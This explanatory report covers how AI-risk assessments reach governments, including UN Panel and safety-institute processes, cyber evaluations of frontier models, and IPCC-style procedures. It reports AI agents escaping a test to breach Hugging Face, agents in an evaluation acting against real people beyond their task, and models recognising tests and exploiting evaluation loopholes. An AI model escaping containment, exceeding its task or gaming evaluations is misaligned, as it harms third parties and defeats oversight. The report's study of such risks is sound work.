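# International scientific assessment of AI risks and how its findings reach national leaders

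## What a scientific assessment is, and what it means to escalate a finding

Governments have begun to ask independent experts what the most capable AI systems can do and what harm they might cause. Two of these efforts are international. The International AI Safety Report is a yearly review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts that the United Nations set up in 2025. Both efforts produce scientific assessments, which are structured judgements written for decision-makers by a group of experts on what the existing evidence shows.

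Publication works well when a conclusion can wait. But experts could learn something about a particular AI model that a head of government may need to know within days, and there may be no agreed way to tell them. The resolution that created the UN Panel, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for one summary report a year, thematic briefs whenever the Panel thinks them necessary, and up to two updates a year to the Assembly. It doesn't specify when the Panel should contact a government urgently or which official would receive the message.

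An incident in 2026 shows how long a published assessment can take. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents (programs that plan and act with little human oversight) escaped a test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI tools. OpenAI did not notice for days, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor whose contents do not represent the organisation's official views. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The UN Panel's assessment came out 67 days later, on 21 September, as the United Nations announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). That is quick for a scientific body, but a leader who had to act in July would have needed another source. The US government evidently had one, since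 the OECD entry mentions the FBI's involvement.

### Four documents that are easy to confuse

| | Who produces it | From what evidence | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The developer, an outside tester, or an AI security institute (a government body that tests advanced models) | Tests of one model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards | The developer first, sometimes a government or the public |
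| Scientific assessment | A group of experts | Existing research, including evaluations | Governments in general, and the public |
| Incident report | The developer, the victim, or a monitor that collects cases | An event in which an AI system caused harm or came close | Regulators, other companies, the public |
| Intelligence warning | An intelligence service | Partial and often secret signs of what may happen next | A few named officials |

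The Hugging Face breach involved nearly all of these. It began inside an evaluation, and a specialist told Scientific American that models had become powerful enough for failed evaluations to affect real systems. The intruder gained access to several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and the OECD monitor classed the event as an incident because harm had occurred rather than merely being possible. The UN Panel's brief is an assessment because it considers the event alongside wider research on AI agents that pursue goals nobody gave them, and separates what happened from what might happen with more capable agents.

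The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* is the closest public counterpart to an intelligence warning. It distinguishes patterns that would be worrying if observed from documented evidence that they are occurring, and defines warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of the means of control). An intelligence service would do something similar using secret sources and for far fewer readers.

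The difference between a finding and an incident also matters, because reporting laws can miss findings that don't involve an incident. A finding is a conclusion about a capability, risk or safeguard, stated with a degree of confidence. If a company discovers in a test that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, it has a finding, but no incident has occurred yet. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found that the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), mostly impose a duty to report only after harm has occurred. By their reading, SB 53 counts even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows.

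### How the present bodies came about

The model for a standing scientific body of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research published by others and does none of its own (IPCC, 2024). Two equivalent bodies now exist for AI, and they took much less time to establish.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC |
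| November 2023 | At the Bletchley Park summit the UK, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, commissions a report on the risks of advanced AI |
| January 2025 | The first International AI Safety Report appears |
| 26 August 2025 | The UN General Assembly establishes its Panel, without a vote |
| February 2026 | The second International AI Safety Report appears |
| 1 July 2026 | The UN Panel releases its Preliminary Report |

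### Two speeds

Findings reach governments through routine reporting, which is published on a fixed schedule whatever the findings are, or through escalation. Escalating a finding or incident means passing it to a more senior level of government without waiting for the next scheduled report, because it may need a decision.

The UN Panel's routine reports are annual. Its members presented the Preliminary Report to governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the next annual report will inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the Panel's co-chairs. This schedule is faster than that of the IPCC, whose cycles take five to seven years, but the Panel's subject also changes faster. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading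 systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become roughly three to eight times longer between one annual report and the next.

Most of the steps that make an assessment believable take time. Specialists reviewed early drafts of the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A combined draft then went to nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, to senior scientists, and to companies and civil society groups. The report was released in February 2026 and draws on evidence published before December 2025.

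By contrast, an alarm service needs a small staff with access to unpublished data, a known recipient for its warnings, and permission to issue them before everyone agrees. It would make a poor assessment body because outsiders could not check its reasoning, a handful of people could not represent the world's governments, and it would sometimes raise alarms that a slower review would have stopped.

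Even if such a body never has to raise an alarm, the demands on it conflict. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single institution could meet them all, because wide participation slows the work and relying on peer-reviewed research excludes the newest information, which companies hold. They recommended two kinds of routine reporting: a slower UN process that closely involved governments, and a yearly report on advanced AI by independent scientists.

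The Panel's September brief falls somewhere in between. The Panel issued it outside the annual cycle, as an advance unedited version, while world leaders were gathering in New York, and its findings needed no UN approval. But the Panel released it to everyone at once and did not ask any particular person or body for a decision. On the same day, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The shared date is not good evidence that the brief led to the declaration, since diplomats usually negotiate such texts well beforehand.

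### The evidence dilemma

Speed matters more because good evidence about AI risks comes late. Both 2026 assessments call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues warn that a government that acts too soon may end up "entrenching ineffective interventions", while one that waits for conclusive data may leave its people exposed to serious harm. The UN Panel writes that policymakers need evidence for their decisions, but once they have it "it might be too late to make them".

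Bengio and colleagues describe two possible errors, acting wrongly and acting late. The Panel's sentence describes only the second, so someone who read nothing else could mistake the dilemma for an argument in favour of acting now.

The events of 2026 illustrate both errors. In February Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", by which they meant AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In September the UN Panel said that three conditions for losing control (a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it) had come together in a real system. The two statements are compatible, because people did stop the agents and the Panel uses a looser definition, which requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. But a minister who had waited for firmer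 evidence after February would still have been waiting when the breach happened. Early action could also have failed to prevent it. For instance, a rule on public releases of models would have done little about agents that escaped during a company's own testing.

Escalation brings this dilemma to someone with authority sooner and with less evidence, but does not resolve it. The thinner evidence is a good reason to state how confident the experts are.

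### Why the experts stop short of advice

Neither assessment tells governments which policy to choose. The usual formula, again from climate, is "policy-relevant, not policy-prescriptive". The IPCC says its reports may project future climate change under different scenarios and discuss what various responses would entail, but do not tell policymakers what to do. The UN resolution calls for "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports, and Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations.

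The launch of the Preliminary Report shows the division of labour. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said the assessment was going to every government that morning and gave governments his own message: "Do not wait." He then left the co-chairs to present their findings, saying he did so out of respect for the Panel's independence.

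Scientists accept the limit mainly because it protects their credibility. Pouget and colleagues give this reason and add that the limit keeps an assessment out of global politics. Governments that would never agree on regulation may still accept a common description of the facts. Another reason is that weighing slower medical progress against a small chance of catastrophe is partly a value judgement, and expertise in machine learning does not entitle anyone to make it for a country.

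In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who earlier negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, calls the arrangement a "fragile equilibrium" because governments want assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and he was wary of shouting because other people can shout too.

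In practice, people disagree about where informing policy ends and prescribing it begins. When IPCC authors drew a diagram of the temperatures at which different climate impacts would set in, a US government reviewer thought it came too close to prescribing policy, while other reviewers found it too cautious. Escalation makes the rule against prescribing policy harder to follow, because whoever interrupts a head of government has already judged that a decision may be needed. They can probably still follow it if the message gives the finding, the confidence in it and the time available, and leaves the choice of response to the recipient.

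### From test to decision

An urgent finding passes through seven stages, any of which can fail: test, synthesis, approval, trigger, alert, recipient, and decision. A routine report needs only the first three before it goes to every government. Experts in a hurry may cut synthesis or approval short, and their finding then arrives with less support.

1. Someone tests a model. The test may miss what it was looking for: Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell a test from real use, so that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

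2. Experts weigh the result against other evidence. They may never see it, since by the UN Panel's account government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

3. Someone approves the wording. At the IPCC, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and Pouget and colleagues warn that political interests can dilute findings when policymakers join in the drafting.

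4. A trigger, meaning a condition fixed in advance, requires or permits an alert. The threshold may be in the wrong hands. Developers define their own risk thresholds, the UN Panel notes, without standardised evaluation or external verification. Guterres has drawn attention to a call for states to explore an institution that could convene them "when capability thresholds are crossed", but that is a proposal.

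5. A body entitled to send the alert sends it. There may be no such body. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed one for the United States, a clearinghouse that would collect evidence of dangerous capabilities from developers and others and pass the noteworthy reports to people able to respond.

6. The recipient, whom the sender should know in advance, reads the alert and has to believe it. Distrust of the messenger can be enough to stop it here. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", a US official said of the UN Panel, in remarks that the Inquirer reported. American companies build many of the leading models, so a warning from the Panel might well concern one of them.

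7. The recipient decides, possibly with no prepared options. In April and June 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises around a fast-moving loss of control at a frontier AI company, and found that the existing means of monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do.

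## Routine testing of AI models and what assessors get to see

The experts who write scientific assessments rely on tests that other people run. Developers test their own models, and AI security institutes do much of the independent checking inside government. The UK's AI Security Institute dates from November 2023 and is the best-funded government-backed body of its kind, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years and publishes enough about its methods for an outsider to follow a test from beginning to end.

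### From access agreement to publication

A test begins when a company agrees to share a model, usually before its release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute cannot legally compel companies to do so, and therefore depends on their goodwill.

The testers then choose a risk area, such as hacking, biology or chemistry. The French institute, INESIA, advises testers who are short of time or computing power to settle first which decision the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change what happens next. It also advises them to start with light tests and go deeper only where they find a signal. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises this advice alongside contributions from other countries.

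The UK institute has written private sets of biology and chemistry questions that cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. It tests hacking skills with practical tasks, from short exercises to simulated company networks.

A low score may mean that a model lacks a skill or that the testers failed to bring it out. Testers therefore give the model tools, repeated attempts and a large budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In its cyber tests, the AI Security Institute also used to allow internet access as standard, with the developers' classifiers (filters that catch requests for help with hacking) switched off. It did this to measure the most a model could do. The public can't get the models in that state.

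Test scores mean little to a minister without a human comparison. The AI Security Institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks in its main cyber suite and used experts' estimates for the rest. It gives expert baselines of 38% on its biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions, and frontier models have far exceeded the biology baseline. These question sets test knowledge, so the results don't show that a novice with a chatbot could make anything in a laboratory.

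The developer can use the results to repair weak safeguards before release, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in this way. Findings also go to national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The public sees only some of them. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold dangerous datasets and ways to bypass safeguards. Developers give access voluntarily, so an institute that publishes embarrassing findings may not get the next model. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this has led an institute to soften a published result.

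### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Anthropic considered the model dangerous enough that the company launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each exercise tests a skill in isolation, while a real intrusion involves dozens of steps in sequence. So the institute also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps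 to attack, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

Mythos Preview made ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. It took over the whole network in three of them, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The institute then received a later version, or checkpoint, of the same model. According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and solved a second network, "Cooling Tower", which no earlier model had solved. In December the institute reported results from a harder network, "Zero Energy".

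| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
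| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 (a twelfth was cut short) |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three completions to six is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If the two versions were equally capable and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, the newer version would have six or more of those successes about 18% of the time by chance. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it improved.

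The scores also depend on how much testers spend on running the model. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100 million token limit, and the institute expects it would have got further with more tokens. An attacker with more money might therefore do better than the testers did.

### From a test score to a real risk

The institute concluded in April that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once given access to the network. The simulation had no defenders watching, few of the security tools that companies normally install, and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The model also failed on Cooling Tower, which simulates a network that includes industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part. The institute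 cautioned that this failure gave little information about the model's skill with industrial systems.

A risk estimate needs several more numbers. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe risk modelling as relating hazards to the likelihood of bad events and the size of the resulting harm. One method they compare, the Bayesian network, represents an attack as a chain in which each stage can succeed only if the earlier ones have. "Six in ten" is an estimate for part of that chain in one artificial setting. An attacker would also have to obtain the model without its safeguards, get into a network worth attacking, and escape notice. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on how to combine these elements, although the code of practice under the EU's AI Act already calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods to do so.

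Sceptics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI reports that some noted that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence of what the models can do, because the public version of a model comes with safeguards that testers switch off, and attackers may need months to make use of a new tool.

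The results on Zero Energy partly address the objection that the April target was too easy. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders planted no route in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. But Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a set-up mistake had started them further inside the network than the testers intended, though without login credentials. An assessor could now say with some confidence that the best models can break into a fairly secure network from a foothold inside it. The test had no human defence team, so it remains unknown whether they could do so while skilled people were trying to stop them.

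### The network of institutes

Institutes in different countries compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

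The new name describes the work fairly well. In July 2026 members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to best practice, which covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's abilities, keep logs and make results comparable. Members have also tested models together, which has taught the institutes more about measurement than about danger. A November 2024 trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B found that small differences in method could change the scores. A 2025 exercise on AI agents was meant to examine testing methods rather than to rate the models.

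The network's published accounts of its work include no requirement that a member warn the others if it finds something alarming. Members also have their own interests. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is housed in the standards agency NIST. In the network's discussions, the center intends to advocate for good measurement and also to "advocate for U.S. interests" (NIST, 2026).

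China is the most important country missing from the network, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek build some of the strongest models outside the US. Its absence only partly limits testing, since some Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough computing power can test those models without permission. The AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro this way and estimated that they were four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It can't do this with models that Chinese developers keep private. Although no Chinese institute takes part in the network, China has a nominee on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, so Chinese experts can comment on that assessment.

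### What assessors cannot see

Membership of the network doesn't give one country access to another's models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a US official told Politico the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

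Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access resumed after 17 days. In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A 17-day delay would hardly affect a yearly report, but it could matter a great deal if the missing model had a dangerous capability that somebody was about to exploit.

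Models that companies use only internally are even harder for assessors to see. The newer version of Mythos Preview changed the institute's estimate within weeks, although no new product had gone on sale. Assessors who wait for a public release may be describing a model that its developer has already improved. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during OpenAI's own testing.

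Companies hold other evidence that would help assessors, such as records of attempted misuse, failed tests and near misses. Some of it is commercially valuable, and some could embarrass the companies or help an attacker, so they have reasons to withhold it.

Government secrecy also limits what assessors see. Britain and Canada agreed in October to share more information, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, and an international panel drawn from many more is unlikely to see what passes through those channels. The UK institute provides part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, but the report can't present the institute's secret test results as evidence that readers could check.

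### Trusted intermediaries

One possible remedy is a trusted intermediary between the companies and the assessors. Developers would send it confidential material such as test logs and results from unreleased models. Its staff would check the material, remove trade secrets and anything that could help an attacker, and combine what remained across companies. Assessors might then learn that, say, three of five developers had an internal model that could complete a certain kind of attack, without learning which three. The American clearinghouse proposed in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* would do some of this work. Jackson and colleagues likewise think progress depends on "transparent and tiered disclosure" combined with independent evaluation.

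This would help most where a company is willing to share but fears its competitors. It would also spare an international panel from guarding dangerous material. However, so few companies develop frontier models that an informed reader could often guess which one an anonymous figure described, and a company that expected this might share less.

The more serious objection is that companies would still choose what to send. If they left out their worst results, even a careful summary would describe a biased sample, and the intermediary's reputation might make that sample look more reliable than it was. The intermediary couldn't correct this by filtering what it received. A fixed list of what every developer must submit would help, especially if the intermediary could inspect the original records and name any company that refused. Without some power of this kind, an intermediary would solve the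 confidentiality problem but wouldn't stop companies from selecting which results to share.

Assessors also might not be able to rely on its summaries, because they would be citing evidence that neither they nor their readers had seen. They could reasonably use the summaries to decide what to investigate, and perhaps to lower their confidence in a reassuring published result, but the summaries alone would be weak support for a major finding.

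### Models that recognise tests, and tests that run out

Even assessors with complete access could get misleading results, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would with a real user, or fail at something it can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models also exploit loopholes in evaluations more often.

A model can't complete a 32-step network takeover by pretending, so a success is good evidence of ability unless the model found a loophole in the scoring. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model may not have used its full ability. When tests measure behaviour, bad conduct deserves attention, but good conduct is only weak reassurance. Assessors should therefore trust alarming test results more than comforting ones, other things being equal.

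The tests are also becoming too easy for the best models. The UK institute summarises its cyber results as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The institute's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that the testers can't calculate a horizon.

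If a model gets every task right, the test can't show how much more it could do. METR, a research non-profit that makes similar estimates for software tasks, has the same difficulty and calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

This makes it hard to say how fast models are improving when governments most want to know. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The institute doesn't know whether they are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and its current tasks are too easy to tell.

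A hard test can take much longer to build than a model takes to solve it. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing a cybersecurity test called Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours. "It was solved the first time we used it," the institute said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

Testing can also stop. In August the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and staff monitoring tests as they ran. The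 Zero Energy runs took place with the internet off. This is safer, but the results may understate what the models could do for a real attacker, who would have internet access.

### What a routine programme would have to fix in advance

At present the institutes test what companies offer them, when companies choose to offer it. A routine programme would need rules that everyone knew before the results came in. Otherwise a developer could withhold a model it was worried about, or an institute could drop a test after an awkward score.

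A testing rule could cover any model above a stated level of capability, including models that a company uses only internally. A rule limited to public releases would miss the models that matter most for early warning. Measuring capability would probably require a short screening test by the developer and an outside check on a sample of the results.

AI development is too fast for yearly tests, although they would fit the schedule of the assessments. The programme could require a new test whenever a developer has a substantially stronger version, and at least every three or four months, perhaps, in case the developer and the institute disagree about what counts as stronger.

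Some tests, and their token limits, have to stay the same so that assessors can compare this year's models with last year's. Others have to change because models eventually get close to the maximum score. Since Zero Energy took five months to prepare, work on a replacement should begin well before the best models reach that point. The programme would also have to state in advance how many attempts each model gets. Ten attempts are enough to show that an attack is possible, but too few to distinguish a modest improvement from luck.

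Raw results include full records of what a model did, and the record of a successful attack is partly a set of instructions. The developer and the testing institute need to see these records. Members of an assessment body could receive the method, the scores and the known faults, with a few cleared members allowed to inspect the records on site. The members would need to know about faults like the misconfiguration in Zero Energy, since a score of 12 out of 12 alone would mislead them.

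Running the tests is cheap compared with preparing them. Mathur reports that a successful attack on Zero Energy cost a median of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The larger expense is skilled staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call them the UK institute's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. If one government pays, its priorities will shape what gets tested, and other countries will depend on its willingness to share. If developers pay the testers directly, they gain more influence over people who already need their permission. Governments could reduce that influence by collecting a levy from developers and passing it on to the institutes, but the institutes would still need a legal right of access to test a model that its developer did not want to share.

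## How the climate, biodiversity, radiation and ozone panels write and approve their reports

Somebody has to weigh test results and report them in terms that governments will take seriously. Four international efforts have long done this for other subjects. The IPCC covers climate change, and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) covers the natural world. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) covers radiation, and expert panels serve the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. The four differ mainly in how much control governments have over the text and in what the recipients can do with it.

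### The IPCC from outline to delivery

Governments have most influence at the beginning and end of an IPCC report, and scientists do most of the work in between. Under the IPCC's rules (2013), experts first draft an outline at a scoping meeting. Member governments then decide whether to produce the report and agree its outline, schedule and budget. Governments argue over the outline even though it lists topics, not conclusions. Oil-producing countries, for example, have sometimes opposed references to "fossil fuel".

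Governments and observer organisations next nominate authors, and the elected officers of each working group choose among the nominees. The officers must balance expertise, region, gender and experience, and should normally include at least two authors from developing countries. The IPCC doesn't pay its authors. The current cycle has 664, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*.

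The authors write a first draft, mostly from peer-reviewed research. They may use unpublished material if they can justify it and reviewers can see it. Each report has a cut-off date for research, but later assessments can consider work that misses it, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said in Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver ‘synthesis’ report only by end of 2029*. Outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment on the first draft. Governments and experts then get at least eight weeks to comment on the second, and each government sends a single set of comments. The IPCC eventually publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can check how the authors responded to a particular government.

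Finally, governments endorse different parts of the report in different ways. They "approve" the summary for policymakers line by line, with lead authors present to check that it agrees with the chapters. They "accept" the chapters, meaning they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not negotiated the wording. They "adopt" the longer part of the synthesis report that closes each cycle, going through it section by section.

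The summary can also affect the chapters. Once governments have accepted a chapter, its authors may make only minor corrections and changes needed to keep it consistent with the summary. They must list those changes in writing, which makes it harder to alter the science for political reasons without being noticed.

The finished reports go to governments and inform the UN climate negotiations. IPCC findings contributed to the 2015 Paris Agreement's commitment to try to limit warming to 1.5°C, according to Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). But the negotiators also work by consensus, and they can fail to agree on a response even when the science is clear. Their November 2026 conference ended without an overarching political decision, as Down To Earth's *After COP31 failure, UN climate chief calls for overhaul of climate diplomacy* reports.

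The current cycle began in July 2023, and the IPCC expects to release its final synthesis in the second half of 2029. A special report on one topic is faster, but negotiators who asked for one on 1.5°C of warming in December 2015 did not receive it until October 2018. The IPCC's procedures have no channel for urgent new findings. It can issue technical papers without a plenary vote on the text, but these may only use material from its existing reports.

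### The dispute over publication dates

Governments can influence a report through its schedule, without changing its text. In October 2026 they failed for the sixth session in a row to agree when to publish the climate panel's three main reports of the current cycle, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). One group of countries wants all three published before the "global stocktake", a formal review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement, ends in November 2028, while the other wants at least one published later.

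India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China have asked for more time to complete the IPCC's assessment. They argue that scientists in poorer countries struggle to publish research before the cut-off and to take time away from their jobs for unpaid work. Their opponents point out that large oil producers are among the strongest supporters of delay. Both arguments may be sound. The IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025, so finishing in 2028 would give them about three years. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) calls this an unprecedented compression. But nearly 120 authors have signed a letter objecting that an assessment can't serve its purpose if it appears after the decisions it should inform.

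The last of the three reports would appear between September 2028 and July 2029 under the four options still being discussed. Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science working group, told Reuters that governments usually approve a timetable in "a matter of minutes".

Governments also failed to agree on a budget for the rest of the cycle. The United States, the biggest funder, left the IPCC in January 2026. Bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), an opinion article by a longtime participant, warns that the trust fund could run out by 2028. The IPCC planned to take up both issues again online from 1 to 3 December.

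### Calibrated language

IPCC authors use a fixed vocabulary so that "likely" means the same thing in every chapter. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales. Confidence ranges from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Likelihood is a probability, which authors can give when they have a statistical analysis or another basis for a number.

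| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so a finding with a 97% chance of being true is "likely" as well as "extremely likely". Authors should pick the narrowest term they can support.

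One advantage is that a minister can see how a judgement has changed without reading the chapters. In 2001 the IPCC judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. In 2007 this became "very likely", and in 2013 it was "extremely likely" that human influence was the dominant cause.

In a series of experiments, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that people tended to read the IPCC's likelihood terms as closer to 50% than intended. Printing the numbers next to the words helped.

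The system also gives scientists a way to handle disagreement. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, praises the IPCC for reporting uncertainty and competing interpretations instead of forcing an artificial consensus. However, the reliability of a probability depends on the judgement behind it, and nobody can yet estimate probabilities for some of the most worrying possibilities.

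### What approval does to a summary

The best-known fight over a summary took place in Berlin in April 2014. Representatives of 107 countries spent six days on a report about limiting climate change, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). They went through its 33-page summary line by line and made dozens of amendments (Raman, 2014, *IPCC's new mitigation report delivers stark warning for action*).

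The draft showed how emissions had grown in countries grouped by income. Developing countries hold industrialised countries historically responsible for climate change, and they objected because they thought the graphs would help those countries recast the question of responsibility, according to The Third Pole's *IPCC author slams report, especially summary*. The 1992 UN climate convention gives heavier duties to a fixed list of mostly rich countries. Grouping countries by current income instead drew attention to fast-growing emissions in places like China, and could have supported a case for new duties. Governments removed the income groups from the summary, but the material stayed in the chapters and the longer technical summary.

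Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and one of the report's coordinating lead authors, complained within days that governments had demanded changes on "purely political, as opposed to scientific bases", Carbon Brief reported. He wrote that governments would approve the part he was responsible for, on international cooperation, only after deleting almost three-quarters of it.

The emissions figures disputed in Berlin were facts, but sorting countries by income was a choice. Showing cumulative emissions since 1850 would have been just as accurate and would have made different countries look responsible. In PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, said the real difficulty was that facts and values were entangled. Still, governments could have asked for a second grouping alongside the first. Instead they deleted the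 material, which left policymakers without an answer to the question of whose emissions were growing.

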